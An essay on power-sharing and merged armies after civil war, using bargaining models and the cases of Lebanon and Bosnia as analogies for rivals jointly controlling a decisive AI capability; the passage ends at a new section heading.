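# Power-sharing and merged armies after civil war as evidence on shared control of AI

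## Why former enemies share an army, and why the promise is hard to keep

Power-sharing after civil war means rules that guarantee each former enemy a part in government, the armed forces, territory or the economy. Mediators now use it routinely. Hoddie (2014) reports in *Managing Conflict after Civil War* that the vast majority of recent peace agreements contained such promises, and that the United Nations kept a power-sharing expert on its standby team of mediators.

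The hardest of these promises concern the army, because whoever commands a country's only army can set aside the rest of the settlement. An army is therefore a decisive capability, meaning a military or technical means that lets any party with sole control of it dominate the others. Civil war settlements offer many cases for studying whether rivals can jointly control such a capability. Proposals for rival states or firms to share one AI capability raise the same question.

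Farag, Jung and colleagues date the literature on power-sharing from "Consociational Democracy", a 1969 article by the political scientist Arend Lijphart. Lijphart looked at Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands, where guaranteed representation reassured minorities that elections would not give the majority all the power. Because those countries were not emerging from civil war, he did not need to ask who would control the armed forces. Later scholars had to consider that question when they took up power-sharing as a way to end wars.

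### What former enemies share

*Power Sharing and Power Relations After Civil War* (Hartzell and Mehler, 2019) sorts power-sharing arrangements into four kinds. Political power-sharing gives each group a proportionate place in central government, through the voting system, civil service appointments or guaranteed seats in the executive. Territorial power-sharing gives a region self-rule short of independence. Economic power-sharing assigns wealth, income, natural resources or production facilities by group. Military power-sharing spreads authority within the state's armed forces.

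Most settlements combine several kinds of power-sharing. The Philippine government's 2014 agreement with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel movement on the island of Mindanao, provided for an autonomous region with its own parliament, a share of the revenue from the island's natural resources, and places for rebel troops in the national army. In Nicaragua, the Contra rebels received 23 self-governing zones in 1990, and the government promised aid to each demobilized fighter and stipends to the widows and children of the dead.

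A guaranteed post is worth little if the other side can take it back without consequence. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023), a study of dictatorships, therefore counts a deal as power-sharing only if the ruler would also lose something by breaking it. Saudi citizens receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of political organizing, but the jobs give them no way to hold the ruler to the bargain, so the study classifies this as a transfer of spoils. Strong legislatures and courts can punish a ruler who breaks a deal, but a country just out of civil war seldom has them, so each side has to rely on force. Military power-sharing therefore matters more than the other three kinds, because cabinet seats, regions and revenues last only as long as somebody can defend them.

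### Ways of sharing an army

*Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018) draws on a database of peace agreements from 1990 to 2016. The researchers found joint command, merged forces, quotas and separate forces, often several in one agreement.

Under joint command, officers from both sides make decisions together, either in a defense council or as holders of senior posts in one general staff. Mozambique's 1992 settlement adopted a strict version, in which an order was valid only if two generals of equal rank, one from each side, had signed it. This mutual veto stops either side from lawfully turning the army on the other, though it restrains only soldiers who wait for valid orders. It also lets either side block anything the army might do. Hoddie reports that critics of power-sharing expect this kind of paralysis wherever each community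 holds a share of authority.

Military integration is the merging of forces that fought each other into one army, and how the fighters enter matters a great deal. In individual integration, they join one by one and commanders spread them across the army's units. In bloc integration, a faction's units enter whole, under their own officers. Mali's 1992 National Pact with rebel movements from the north combined elements of both. Rebel fighters were to join the uniformed services individually, voluntarily and according to competence, but special units made up mainly of these fighters would also operate for one year. In Angola, a 2002 agreement let the high command of the rebel movement UNITA choose which UNITA officers and soldiers would enter the national army.

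Bloc integration is easier for a faction to accept because the faction can still fight if the deal fails, but that ability also lets it start the fighting itself. Its officers keep custody of the weapons (physical possession, not the legal right to direct them), and the new army may contain what Bell and colleagues call "forces within forces". Individual integration removes that danger but leaves each fighter among former enemies.

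Quotas fix each side's share of the posts. Renamo, the rebel movement in Mozambique, received half of the places at every level, even in the navy, where it had never had a role. Bell and colleagues caution that a quota for an armed movement differs from a quota for an ethnic group. A movement's quota brings in its own fighters, but recruiters can fill an ethnic quota with people who have no loyalty to the movement.

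In rare cases each side keeps its own army, as in Bosnia under the Dayton Accords of 1995. Hoddie, like Hartzell and Mehler, classes this as military power-sharing, but "power-dividing" describes it better because the forces stay separate. (The political scientists Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild use that term more broadly, for a constitution with limited government and many overlapping elected bodies on the American model. According to Hoddie, no country had adopted such a constitution after a civil war as of 2014.) A faction may also keep a residual force, armed strength outside joint command, either openly or in secret, whatever the agreement provides for the rest of its forces.

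Integration is expensive because it enlarges the army when a poor country ought to shrink it. Armed groups left out of the deal may also learn that violence earns places in the army. Negotiators accept these drawbacks because the alternative is to ask one side to disarm and trust the other.

### The commitment problem

Fighting destroys lives and property, so for almost any war there should be some division of the stakes that both sides would have preferred to fighting. Hatred or misjudgment may stop them from finding it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that even without either, such a deal can fail because one side will later gain by breaking it and both sides know this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

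Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often solve this problem, because someone who cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. That doesn't work here, because the victim of a successful cheat is dead and can't retaliate. A faction that has lost its weapons is in much the same position.

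Even when two sides cannot divide an army, they could still reach a bargain over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that they could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction of war. They don't because the loser of the draw could refuse the result and fight anyway. On this view, making any agreement to share the army hold is harder than finding a fair one.

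### A simple model

The following model simplifies the ones that Fearon and Powell use. Two sides share control of something that yields a value of 1 in every period. A benefit one period from now is worth d times the same benefit today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Permanent sole control is then worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d = 0.9.

Either side can try to seize everything. Side i wins for good with probability pᵢ and gets nothing if it loses, and it pays a cost cᵢ either way. An attempt is therefore worth pᵢ/(1 − d) − cᵢ. A peaceful share sᵢ in every period is worth sᵢ/(1 − d). Comparing the two, side i honors its share only if

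sᵢ ≥ pᵢ − (1 − d)cᵢ.

The two shares cannot add up to more than 1, so a stable division exists only if

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 + (1 − d)(c₁ + c₂).

The probabilities on the left can add up to more than 1 because each is a side's chance of success if it strikes first. If striking first brought no advantage, they would add up to exactly 1, and any cost of fighting would leave room for a deal. The excess over 1 measures the advantage of striking first. In this form, the condition matches Fearon's result that no self-enforcing peace exists once that advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

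If d = 0.9 and the cost to each side is 1, the limit is 1.2. If each side would succeed with probability 0.6, each insists on at least half, and an equal split just satisfies both. If each would succeed with probability 0.7, each insists on at least 0.6, and no division can satisfy both. An equal split would still be worth 5 to each side, compared with 4 each from a war that both start at once on even terms. But, like the gunslingers, either side could do better by striking first, which would be worth 6.

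Greater patience does not help, because the attacker bears the losses from fighting only once and enjoys the prize for ever. If d rises to 0.99, the limit falls to 1.02. Powell regards this effect as an artifact of how such models treat these losses, and thinks it is more natural to assume that fighting destroys a fraction of everything the prize will ever yield. The limit then no longer depends on d. If a war destroys one sixth of the value, for instance, the limit is 1.2 however patient the rivals are.

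Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every bargain. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon suggests that the temptation to strike first more often narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war.

### When power is about to shift

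Fearon thinks the more common problem is a change in relative strength that both sides can foresee. With d still at 0.9 and both costs still at 1, suppose that side 1 would win a war today with probability 0.5, and that this probability will rise to 0.9 next period and stay there.

From next period on, side 1 could get 9 − 1 = 8 by fighting, so it will not settle for a share below 0.8. Side 2 can then keep at most 0.2 per period. That stream is worth 2 when it starts next period and 1.8 today. Even if side 1 hands over everything in the current period, the deal is worth only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to side 2. Fighting now, while the odds are even, is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so side 2 fights.

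War leaves both sides worse off, since it gives each 4 and a permanent equal split would give each 5. Side 1 would gladly promise such a split today, and side 2 would accept it if the promise were believable. But next period, side 1 would have 5 when it could get 8, so the deal can fail even if side 1 is neither greedy nor dishonest. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Side 2 attacks for that reason, not because it expects side 1 to attack later.

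Powell turned this into a general rule that bargaining breaks down when what a side can secure by force shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace preserves. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2. The speed of the shift also matters. If side 1's chance of winning rose to 0.9 in three even steps, one per period, and side 1 ceded everything until then, the deal would be worth about 4.2 to side 2, slightly more than fighting, so the war need not happen. A rising side can also give away some of the sources of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals for territorial gains.

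Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, largely because Finnish leaders expected him to use the advantage to press for more. Conceding soldiers and weapons shifts power most of all, since a faction that hands over a garrison also gives up its means of resisting the next demand. But later work by Fearon, which Powell discusses, found that such bargaining need not end in war. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, one side gives ground step by step and nobody fights. War becomes a danger when a single concession changes the odds sharply, as when the next strip of land contains a mountain pass. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys part of the prize, only a fairly large jump in the odds is sure to bring war.

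### Disarmament and the case for a guarantor

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that disarmament after a civil war does involve such a jump. By Walter's count, 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended at the negotiating table, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. Unwillingness to talk does not explain the gap, since formal negotiations took place in 17 of 41 civil wars and 94 percent of these produced at least a ceasefire. Over a slightly longer period, to 1992, 62 percent of civil war negotiations led to a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of those bargains. Only about a third of all negotiations ended in a settlement that took effect.

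States that make peace withdraw behind their borders with their armies intact, so a surprise attack leaves them roughly where they were before the peace. After a civil war, the enemies have to live in one state and, in Walter's account, cannot keep separate armies. Bosnia kept rival armies after 1995, so this is a strong tendency, not a law. Where former enemies do give up their separate armies, each side reaches a point after which it can no longer defend itself.

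Disarming by small, reciprocal steps delays that point without removing it, and an opponent need only wait for it. A plan that is 95 percent free of risk may look good on paper, but the other 5 percent is a risk of death for the people concerned. New joint institutions cannot offer much protection either, because they are untested and staffed by the former enemies themselves. The hopeful result about gradual concessions assumed that no single step changes the odds by much, but if Walter is right, one of the steps always does.

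Walter's remedy is a guarantor, an outside party able and willing to punish whoever breaks the deal. For its promise to be credible, the guarantor must have its own interest in the outcome, such as investments, an alliance or an old colonial tie. It must also have enough force to punish either side, and it must show its resolve, for example by stationing troops at borders or where fighters assemble to disarm. Britain placed forces in Zimbabwe as a tripwire. The Anya Nya rebels of southern Sudan delayed signing the 1972 Addis Ababa agreement until Haile Selassie, the emperor of neighboring Ethiopia, personally guaranteed their safety.

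In the model, a guarantor raises the cost of an attack. With chances of 0.7 each, a punishment that doubles each side's cost from 1 to 2 raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.4, which makes an equal split just possible. In the example of shifting power, an extra penalty of about 0.63 for whoever attacks prevents the war. These penalties are small compared with a prize worth 10, but both sides have to be sure of them, and they have to last as long as the temptation to attack. Walter expects a guarantor to be needed mainly until a new government and a new national army exist. That is long enough if neither side ends up controlling the new army. If one faction comes to dominate it, the temptation to attack returns when the guarantor leaves.

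Walter found that negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none did. A pattern this consistent raises the suspicion that outside powers prefer to guarantee settlements that would have held anyway, and scholars have since tested the claim on larger sets of cases. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* challenges it more directly by asking whether that region's settlements needed forceful guarantees at all.

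Another argument for power-sharing does not depend on enforcement. A leader who agrees to share power gives up on victory and faces followers who call the deal a sellout. Hoddie describes this as a costly signal: a leader who meant to cheat would be less willing to accept those consequences, so accepting them gives the other side some evidence of the leader's intentions. The argument is sound, but it concerns only intentions at the time of signing. Side 1 in the example could be sincere today and still demand its 0.8 next period.

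Without a guarantor or strong institutions, the remaining way to make a promise believable is to let the weaker side stay armed. Meng and colleagues call this a double-edged sword, because a rival who keeps weapons can punish a ruler who reneges but can also overthrow the ruler. The arrangement works only if the rival is strong enough to punish a breach and content not to attack, and if the ruler accepts the loss of power. In the model, no deal is possible when each side has a 0.7 chance of success in an attack. If each side keeps a residual force that is useful only in defense, and this cuts the other's chance to 0.6, an equal split holds. If the same force also adds 0.1 to its owner's chance in an attack, the chances return to 0.7 each and no deal is possible. Few weapons are useful only in defense, and a rival deciding whether to strike first has to guess how its opponent means to use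 them.

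## Lebanon: a mixed army beside a militia that kept its weapons

After its civil war of 1975 to 1990, Lebanon had a mixed national army and one militia that kept its weapons. The army has held together since. It has never taken the militia's weapons by force, and its commanders fear that trying to would break the army apart.

No religious community has a majority in Lebanon, so politicians have divided the offices of state among the communities since independence. Under the National Pact, an unwritten agreement of 1943, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. The army's commander is also a Maronite. Before the war Maronites held more than half of all officer posts, according to Moussa's *Loyalties and Group Formation in the Lebanese Officer Corps* (2016). Most of the rank and file were Muslims, and the Strategic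 Studies Institute's *Rebuilding Armed Forces* (2011) puts the Shia share at about 60 percent.

### How the army split

The army's first commander, Fouad Chehab, thought it was too fragile to get involved in domestic quarrels. In 1958 President Camille Chamoun ordered him to crush an armed opposition. Chehab refused because he expected his troops to split along political and religious lines. He used them only to contain the uprising and guard the main roads and centers of power. Later that year he became president.

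Later presidents did send the army in. The Public Source's *Arming the State Against the Nation*, an essay by a historian of the Lebanese army, traces two of its breakups to such orders. In 1975 army units went out piecemeal to support Christian parties against the Lebanese left and Palestinian guerrillas. In January 1976 Ahmad al-Khatib, a young Sunni officer, broke away to found the rival Lebanese Arab Army, and about 3,000 soldiers joined him. Until then the army had held together fairly well. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Lebanon's Army in Limbo*, only 5 percent of its soldiers had deserted after eight months of war, compared with 24 percent of the Internal Security Forces, the national police.

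The army broke up a second time when it was probably better prepared than ever before. After Israel invaded in 1982, President Amine Gemayel set out to restore the state's authority with American help. US Marines and Special Forces trained more than 10,000 men, a third of the army and two thirds of its combat troops. Soldiers from the Druze, a small religious community of the mountains, nevertheless deserted in September 1983, when their brigade fought Druze militias. In February 1984 Gemayel sent troops against the main Druze party and against Amal, a Shia movement. Amal's leader, Nabih Berri, called on Shia soldiers to join him rather than obey orders to shell the districts he controlled.

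Many did, and Christian soldiers posted in West Beirut then crossed to East Beirut. Within weeks the army had broken into semi-autonomous regional brigades. A Shia former soldier recalled that his unit's target was a suburb where he had lived and still had relatives. Others had to think about going home on leave to a village that the other side might control, and American training had done nothing about either problem.

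The third split began in 1988, when Gemayel left office without a successor and named the army's commander, Michel Aoun, caretaker prime minister. By 1989, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform*, Aoun led about 20,000 mostly Christian soldiers, and the army's other 22,000 soldiers were mostly Muslim. An officer Moussa interviewed said the two halves did not fire on each other, because men who had graduated from the military academy together could not. Aoun fought Syrian troops in Lebanon and then the Lebanese Forces, a Christian militia. Syrian troops defeated him in October 1990.

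Soldiers don't always side with their own community. In Aoun's last campaign, his mainly Christian units fought a Christian militia, although many of their officers thought this could only weaken the Christians.

### Taif and the rebuilt army

In October 1989 Lebanese members of parliament agreed in the Saudi city of Taif on terms for ending the war. They kept the division of offices by community but changed the shares. Parliament had had six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones, and would now have equal numbers. Much of the president's power passed to the cabinet, where major decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a bloc with more than a third of the ministers can stop them. The militias were to disband and give up their weapons within six months, while the army extended its authority over the whole country with Syrian support.

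Syria thus became the settlement's guarantor. It had the interest and the troops that Walter's theory requires, but it was far from impartial, and its allies did best in the new order. Its forces stayed in Lebanon until April 2005.

Émile Lahoud, who replaced Aoun as commander, rebuilt the army under Syrian protection. He took back about 3,000 of Aoun's Christian soldiers, partly because the army needed trained men and partly to preserve its religious balance. In 1991 the government accepted the resignations of 221 officers, 161 of them Christian, under a law that let them retire early without financial loss.

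Half of each intake of officer cadets had to be Christian and half Muslim, a rule that dated from 1978 but that the army applied strictly only after the war. The army also divided senior posts among the communities. If a Sunni commanded a company, his deputy had to be a Christian, perhaps Greek Orthodox, and the brigade's commander should then be a Christian of another church. A military council at the top of the army represented the six main communities. Lahoud broke up the old brigades, each of which had belonged largely to one community, and mixed the communities in every unit. The command also moved units between regions so that they would not form lasting ties in one community's territory. By 1998 the army had grown to 65,000 people in 12 brigades.

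Far fewer militiamen joined this army than the militias had wanted. In 1991 the Lebanese Forces, Amal and the main Druze party wanted the state to absorb more than 36,000 of their members. The government offered 16,000 places across all state institutions, half for Christians and half for Muslims. The army eventually took 3,075 former militiamen by the Arab Reform Initiative's count, or 4,000 by the Strategic Studies Institute's. They joined as individuals, and most came from Amal and the Druze party.

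The Lebanese Forces, the largest Christian militia, stayed almost entirely outside the army. The Strategic Studies Institute blames the army, which rejected nearly all of the 8,700 men the militia put forward and mistreated the 100 it accepted until they left. The Arab Reform Initiative adds that few of the militia's members came forward to enlist. Disarmament was uneven too. The Lebanese Forces shipped heavy weapons to Africa and Yugoslavia rather than surrender them to the state, the Druze party returned its arsenal to Syria, and nobody collected small arms.

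Dividing posts among religious communities has made the army widely acceptable but rather hard to run. Only about 300 Christians now apply to the military academy each year, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 Muslims, so a quota meant to curb Christian dominance now protects the Christians' half share. Promotions depend on deals between party leaders. Three seats on the military council fell vacant in 2013 and were still empty when Moussa wrote in early 2016. Ministers had twice postponed the commander's retirement because they could not agree on a successor. The army also had more than 500 brigadier generals, although its organizational chart allowed for 160.

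The mixed army itself probably did not keep the peace. Syrian troops backed the settlement for its first 15 years, and *United They Fall* (Krebs and Licklider 2016), whose cases include Lebanon, found little evidence that merging armies prevents a return to war.

### Why Hezbollah kept its weapons

Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed Shia party and militia, was the only large militia that did not disband. It was fighting Israel in the part of southern Lebanon that Israel still occupied, and the government classed Hezbollah's fighters as a resistance movement. In 1992, Prime Minister Rafik Hariri's cabinet made it official that the army would keep order at home while Hezbollah fought Israel. Lebanese politicians summed up this doctrine as "the army, the people, and the resistance".

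The arrangement suited Syria, which controlled Lebanon's defense policy and did not want to be drawn into a regional war. The Lebanese army was too weak to confront Israel in any case. In effect, Lebanon combined military integration with power-dividing, since Hezbollah had its own domain, which the merged army did not enter.

Israel left the south in 2000, which removed the main justification for the exemption, but Hezbollah kept its weapons and later cabinets continued to call it legitimate. After Syria withdrew in 2005, no outside power had troops in the country to enforce the rest of Taif. The army also accommodated Hezbollah. Moussa reports that even officers who strongly opposed Hezbollah ignored its secret weapons transports when they served in the south. A full demobilization today might involve some 40,000 fighters, compared with slightly fewer than 80,000 people in the whole army.

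### Does the army hold together because it stays out?

A common explanation for the army's survival is that it stays out of disputes between communities. The Strategic Studies Institute attributes the army's cohesion in the early war years to this noninvolvement. The Arab Reform Initiative argues that the army can act as an arbiter only as long as it takes no side. The army is popular, though not because of victories. In a survey cited by the Strategic Studies Institute, 75 percent of respondents agreed that Lebanese trust their army, but only 42 percent agreed that Lebanese trust the state. Agreement about the army ranged from 65 percent among Maronites to 81 percent among Shia.

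In May 2008, Fouad Siniora's government decided to dismantle Hezbollah's private communications network and dismiss an airport security officer allied with the party. Hezbollah and its allies responded by seizing large parts of West Beirut. The army placed itself between the two sides and fought neither. The government then withdrew both decisions, and the army's commander, Michel Suleiman, became president within weeks.

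The army survived, but neutrality also carried risks. Sunni politicians accused the army of helping Hezbollah by standing aside, and around 100 Sunni officers submitted their resignations in protest. It is unclear how serious the resignations were. Saad Hariri, Rafik's son and by then the leading Sunni politician, told the American ambassador that they were symbolic, and Suleiman claimed that politicians had encouraged them and that no officer had left. Even so, an army that stays out of a fight between unequal forces lets the stronger one win, and the losing community may blame the army for that.

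A year earlier, the army had stayed united while fighting Fatah al-Islam, a radical Sunni group that had established itself in Nahr al-Bared, a Palestinian refugee camp in the north. The army took three months to defeat the group and destroyed the camp in the process, but no Sunni soldier defected. It later fought Sunni militants in the Lebanese towns of Sidon, Arsal and Tripoli. Moussa counted only four Sunni defectors between the start of the Syrian war in 2011 and early 2016.

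So the army can fight members of a community that fills part of its own ranks. These battles differed from 1984 mainly in their politics. At Nahr al-Bared the army could present its opponents as terrorists and enemies of the state, and most of the fighting took place in a Palestinian area, not in the soldiers' own neighborhoods. In the later clashes Saad Hariri publicly supported the army. In 1984 the leader of the largest Shia movement told Shia soldiers to disobey. Non-use is therefore too broad an explanation for the army's cohesion. A narrower explanation fits better: the army stays whole unless it has to fight a force that a major community's leaders defend.

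Even the narrower claim rests on few cases, and in most of them commanders chose when to use the army. Chehab and Suleiman held their troops back when they expected the army to split, so nobody knows whether the troops would have obeyed. The two presidents who overruled such caution, in 1975 and 1984, did so before Lahoud mixed the army's units.

### The disarmament dispute of 2025 and 2026

After Hezbollah lost heavily in a war with Israel in 2024, the government of Prime Minister Nawaf Salam saw a chance to disarm it. Cruise (2026), in *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street*, describes what followed. In August 2025 the cabinet decided to confine weapons to six official forces by the end of the year. Hezbollah said it would treat the decision as if it did not exist. In September the army's commander, Rodolphe Haykal, presented his plan, which had no timeline,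 and five Shia ministers walked out. One of them argued that a decision taken without Shia ministers was void under Lebanon's power-sharing system. Five ministers out of 24 fall short of a blocking third, so he was in effect claiming a mutual veto that Taif's voting rule does not provide.

The army began in the south, between the Litani River and the Israeli border, and in January 2026 it announced that the state alone held arms there. Hezbollah had not obstructed this phase but refused to cooperate farther north. On March 2 it fired on Israel in retaliation for US-Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader. Israel responded with heavy bombing and later a ground invasion. The cabinet banned Hezbollah's military activities on the day of the attack, but Haykal reportedly refused, in a heated exchange with Salam, to send his troops to confront Hezbollah directly.

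On June 26 Lebanon, Israel and the United States signed a framework agreement in Washington. Under it, Lebanese soldiers are to take over the south one zone at a time and confiscate weapons, while Israel withdraws in phases. Reuters' *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026) described the first such handover, in July. In August, Gebeily's *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops* (2026) reported that Lebanon and Israel had also agreed on a shortlist of countries that might send troops to verify the disarmament.

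The zone-by-zone plan does not settle which side must finally trust the other. Israel still holds about 6 percent of Lebanon and will complete its withdrawal only after Hezbollah has disarmed, but Hezbollah will not disarm while Israel occupies Lebanese land. Hezbollah did not sign the agreement and calls it null and void, and its leader, Naim Qassem, has equated giving up its weapons with annihilation. Foreign troops who verify disarmament would not necessarily guarantee the safety of the people who had disarmed.

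The dispute reached the courts in the autumn. On October 5 the authorities stopped a truck carrying roughly half a tonne of explosives, which Qassem later acknowledged as Hezbollah's. The Lebanese Forces, now a political party, wanted the case to go to the Judicial Council, a state security court whose verdicts are final. The party's four ministers boycotted the cabinet to press for the referral, according to Naharnet's *LF to boycott cabinet until explosives case referred to Judicial Council* (2026). On December 1 the cabinet agreed to refer the case. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out, and its supporters blocked roads around Beirut for days.

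Washington has threatened to suspend aid to the army, while Qassem wants Salam to reverse the March ban. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters' Insult to Taif Agreement 'High Treason'* (2026) reported on December 6 that Salam had refused to reverse it. But he has also said, in an interview that Anadolu Agency's *Lübnan Başbakanı Selam* covered in July, that his government is trying to prevent an armed clash. That leaves him dependent on the army, which will not disarm Hezbollah by force, and on the cooperation of Hezbollah, which refuses to give up its weapons.

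### Would the army split?

Faysal Itani puts the Shia share of the army's soldiers at about a quarter (Itani, Khatib and colleagues 2026, *How Can Lebanon's Partners Help Strengthen the Lebanese Armed Forces?*), while The Public Source puts it at about a third. Itani warns that Shia soldiers might refuse to fight their compatriots or even turn their guns on fellow soldiers. The command could not simply leave reluctant soldiers in barracks, because disarming Hezbollah by force would take most of the army's combat troops, as the campaign of 1983-84 did. A senior officer told the Arab Reform Initiative that Israel's attacks since March have made the demand for disarmament completely illegitimate to Shia officers. Low pay also weakens the army. Military pay is worth about 30 percent of what it was before the economic crisis of 2019, and many soldiers live on second jobs.

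Others think the danger is smaller than the command suggests. The Arab Reform Initiative expects some defections but thinks they would probably do less damage than in the civil war, because no brigade now belongs to one community. That seems right about the worst outcome, since a rebel officer could no longer lead away a Shia brigade. But the mixing is less reassuring for the operation itself, because every unit would include men with doubts. Itani, despite his warnings, considers the army more capable than people often assume. The episodes of 2007 and 2008 also suggest that Lebanese officers complain, and even offer to resign, far more often than they leave.

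The fear of a split also serves several people's interests. Chehab, Suleiman and the current president, Joseph Aoun, all rose from army commander to president as compromise candidates, and a commander who attacks a major community's militia gives up that prospect. Politicians can blame the army for delays they caused. Hezbollah benefits most. *How a push to disarm Hezbollah is deepening divisions in Lebanon* (Sewell and Mroue, 2026) reports that one of the group's lawmakers has warned of civil war if the government tries to disarm it by force. These motives don't show that the fear is false, but they do make officers' and politicians' warnings weak evidence by themselves.

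Better evidence comes from what leaders and soldiers did in December 2026. Ya Libnan's *Hezbollah fails to sway Lebanese gov't over explosives case* (2026) reported that the army and police kept Hezbollah's supporters from closing roads for long. Berri, whose call to Shia soldiers had split the army in 1984, did not send Amal's followers into the streets. Naharnet's *Berri rejects street escalation, vows Amal ministers will not quit* (2026) reported that Berri, now speaker of parliament, kept his ministers in the cabinet and said that confrontation could take place through politics and law. If soldiers follow their community's politicians, the army is less likely to split as it did in 1984 while Berri keeps to that position. But his ministers opposed the referral too, and Shia soldiers would find an order to storm Hezbollah's depots much harder to accept than a court case.

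## Bosnia: rival armies merged under a three-member presidency

Bosnia and Herzegovina ended its 1992 to 1995 war with three armies, which it merged into one ten years later. Its presidency has three members, one each for the Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims), the Serbs and the Croats. By law, the army can act only if all three agree, so any one of them can keep it in its barracks. In Lebanon, by contrast, commanders keep the army out of some fights because they fear it would split. Civil war has not returned to Bosnia, but foreign troops have stayed there since the war ended.

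### What Dayton left in place

The peace agreement, negotiated in Dayton, Ohio, split the country into two self-governing entities. The Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina is about 70 percent Bosniak and 22 percent Croat, and Republika Srpska is 81 percent Serb. The entities hold every power that the constitution does not expressly give to the central state.

The constitution, which is part of the agreement, contains several vetoes. Two members of the presidency can outvote the third on most matters, but the third can declare that a decision harms a vital interest of his or her entity. If the Serb member does so, a two-thirds vote in Republika Srpska's assembly cancels the decision. The Bosniak and Croat members can appeal in the same way to their own people's delegates in the Federation's parliament. In the state parliament, a law normally needs votes from at least a third of the members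 from each entity. The upper house has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. If most of one group objects that a law harms its vital interest, the law needs a majority in all three groups.

The constitution contained little about the armies. It barred each entity's forces from entering the other's territory without the consent of that territory's government and the presidency. Because it did not assign the armies to the state, they stayed with the entities. *The Orao Affair*, Short's history of the merger, argues that nobody planned this. Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who led the talks, wrote that a single army was impossible because NATO would not commit to disarming the parties. He also called the two opposing armies the agreement's most serious flaw. The only link between the armies was a Standing Committee on Military Matters, which did not meet until 1998.

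The Federation's army was itself a merger of two forces, one mostly Bosniak and one Croat, that had fought each other until 1994. Its three Bosniak corps and one Croat corps served together only at headquarters, and kept separate supplies and bank accounts. In 1998 Croatia provided 83 percent of the Croat component's funding. When the main Croat party tried to set up self-rule in 2001, it asked Croat soldiers to refuse orders from non-Croats, and Croat officers received money for leaving their posts. The attempt failed after international investigators examined the bank that had financed it and after Croatia declared support for the Bosnian state.

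Meanwhile the Serb army was falling behind the Federation's, which an American program supplied with tanks, artillery and helicopters. By 2003 the Federation had 14,000 soldiers and Republika Srpska 6,500. Fearon's argument about shifting power implies that a side in this position has a reason to fight before it grows weaker. Republika Srpska did not fight, probably because its army had been close to defeat in 1995 and would now have had to face NATO troops as well.

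### How the armies merged

The armies had shrunk from about 430,000 soldiers at the end of the war to 34,000 in 2001, but they still cost about 6 percent of national income, four times the European average. Foreign auditors warned that by 2002 the Federation would be able to pay only a third of its soldiers and Republika Srpska two-thirds. In July 2001 the presidency announced that it wanted to join NATO's Partnership for Peace, a cooperation program that can lead to membership. NATO demanded state-level command of the armies, though not yet a single army. In May 2002 the Serb member of the presidency vetoed legislation to reorganize the armies at state level.

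Two scandals weakened Serb opposition to merging the armies. In September 2002 the US embassy raised suspicions that Orao, an aviation company in Republika Srpska, was helping Iraq's air force in breach of a UN embargo. Republika Srpska's defense ministry investigated and cleared the company. NATO-led peacekeepers then searched Orao's premises and found a letter, written two weeks after the American warning, that asked the Iraqis to hide Serbian-language manuals. Washington threatened sanctions. Republika Srpska's defense minister and its army's chief of staff resigned. Mirko Šarović, the Serb member of the presidency, had chaired the council that oversaw Orao's deal with Iraq, and he resigned in April 2003. That month peacekeepers also discovered that a Serb military intelligence unit had been spying on international organizations and the Federation's army.

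Paddy Ashdown, a British politician, used the scandals to push for a merger. He was then High Representative, the international official who oversees the civilian side of Dayton. Since 1997 the High Representative has had the "Bonn powers" to impose laws and dismiss officials. Ashdown abolished Republika Srpska's Supreme Defence Council, deleted references to sovereignty from its constitution and set up a Defence Reform Commission. The commission's members came from the state, both entities and international organizations.

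The Defence Reform Commission's first plan, in September 2003, created a state defense ministry and put both armies under one operational chain of command, but the entities kept most control of personnel, supplies and training. *AFBIH* (2005), the commission's second report, explains why this partial merger failed. The new ministry could set standards but met "considerable institutional inertia" when it tried to apply them, and parts of the command chain were not fully under anyone's control. NATO also wanted better cooperation with the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. The second plan abolished the entities' defense ministries and commands, along with conscription and a reserve of 60,000. A new defense law passed in 2005, and the single force began work on January 1, 2006.

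Short considers the Orao affair the key to the merger. The affair removed leaders who stood in the way, but the first reform after it left both armies in place. Ashdown, who told Short that the idea of a single army "started with me", also had reason to stress how he had used the affair. Raffi Gregorian, the NATO official who co-chaired the second commission, gave Short an additional explanation. The commission's mandate did not require a single army, but the Serb leaders themselves asked for a reform complete enough to satisfy NATO because they had lost so much support in each round that they did not want another.

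The terms also suited them better than simply surrendering their army would have. They gave up a small, badly equipped force and kept a veto over a joint one. Unlike most weapons, a veto can't be used to attack, but it works only if someone punishes soldiers who ignore it.

### Mixed brigades, separate battalions

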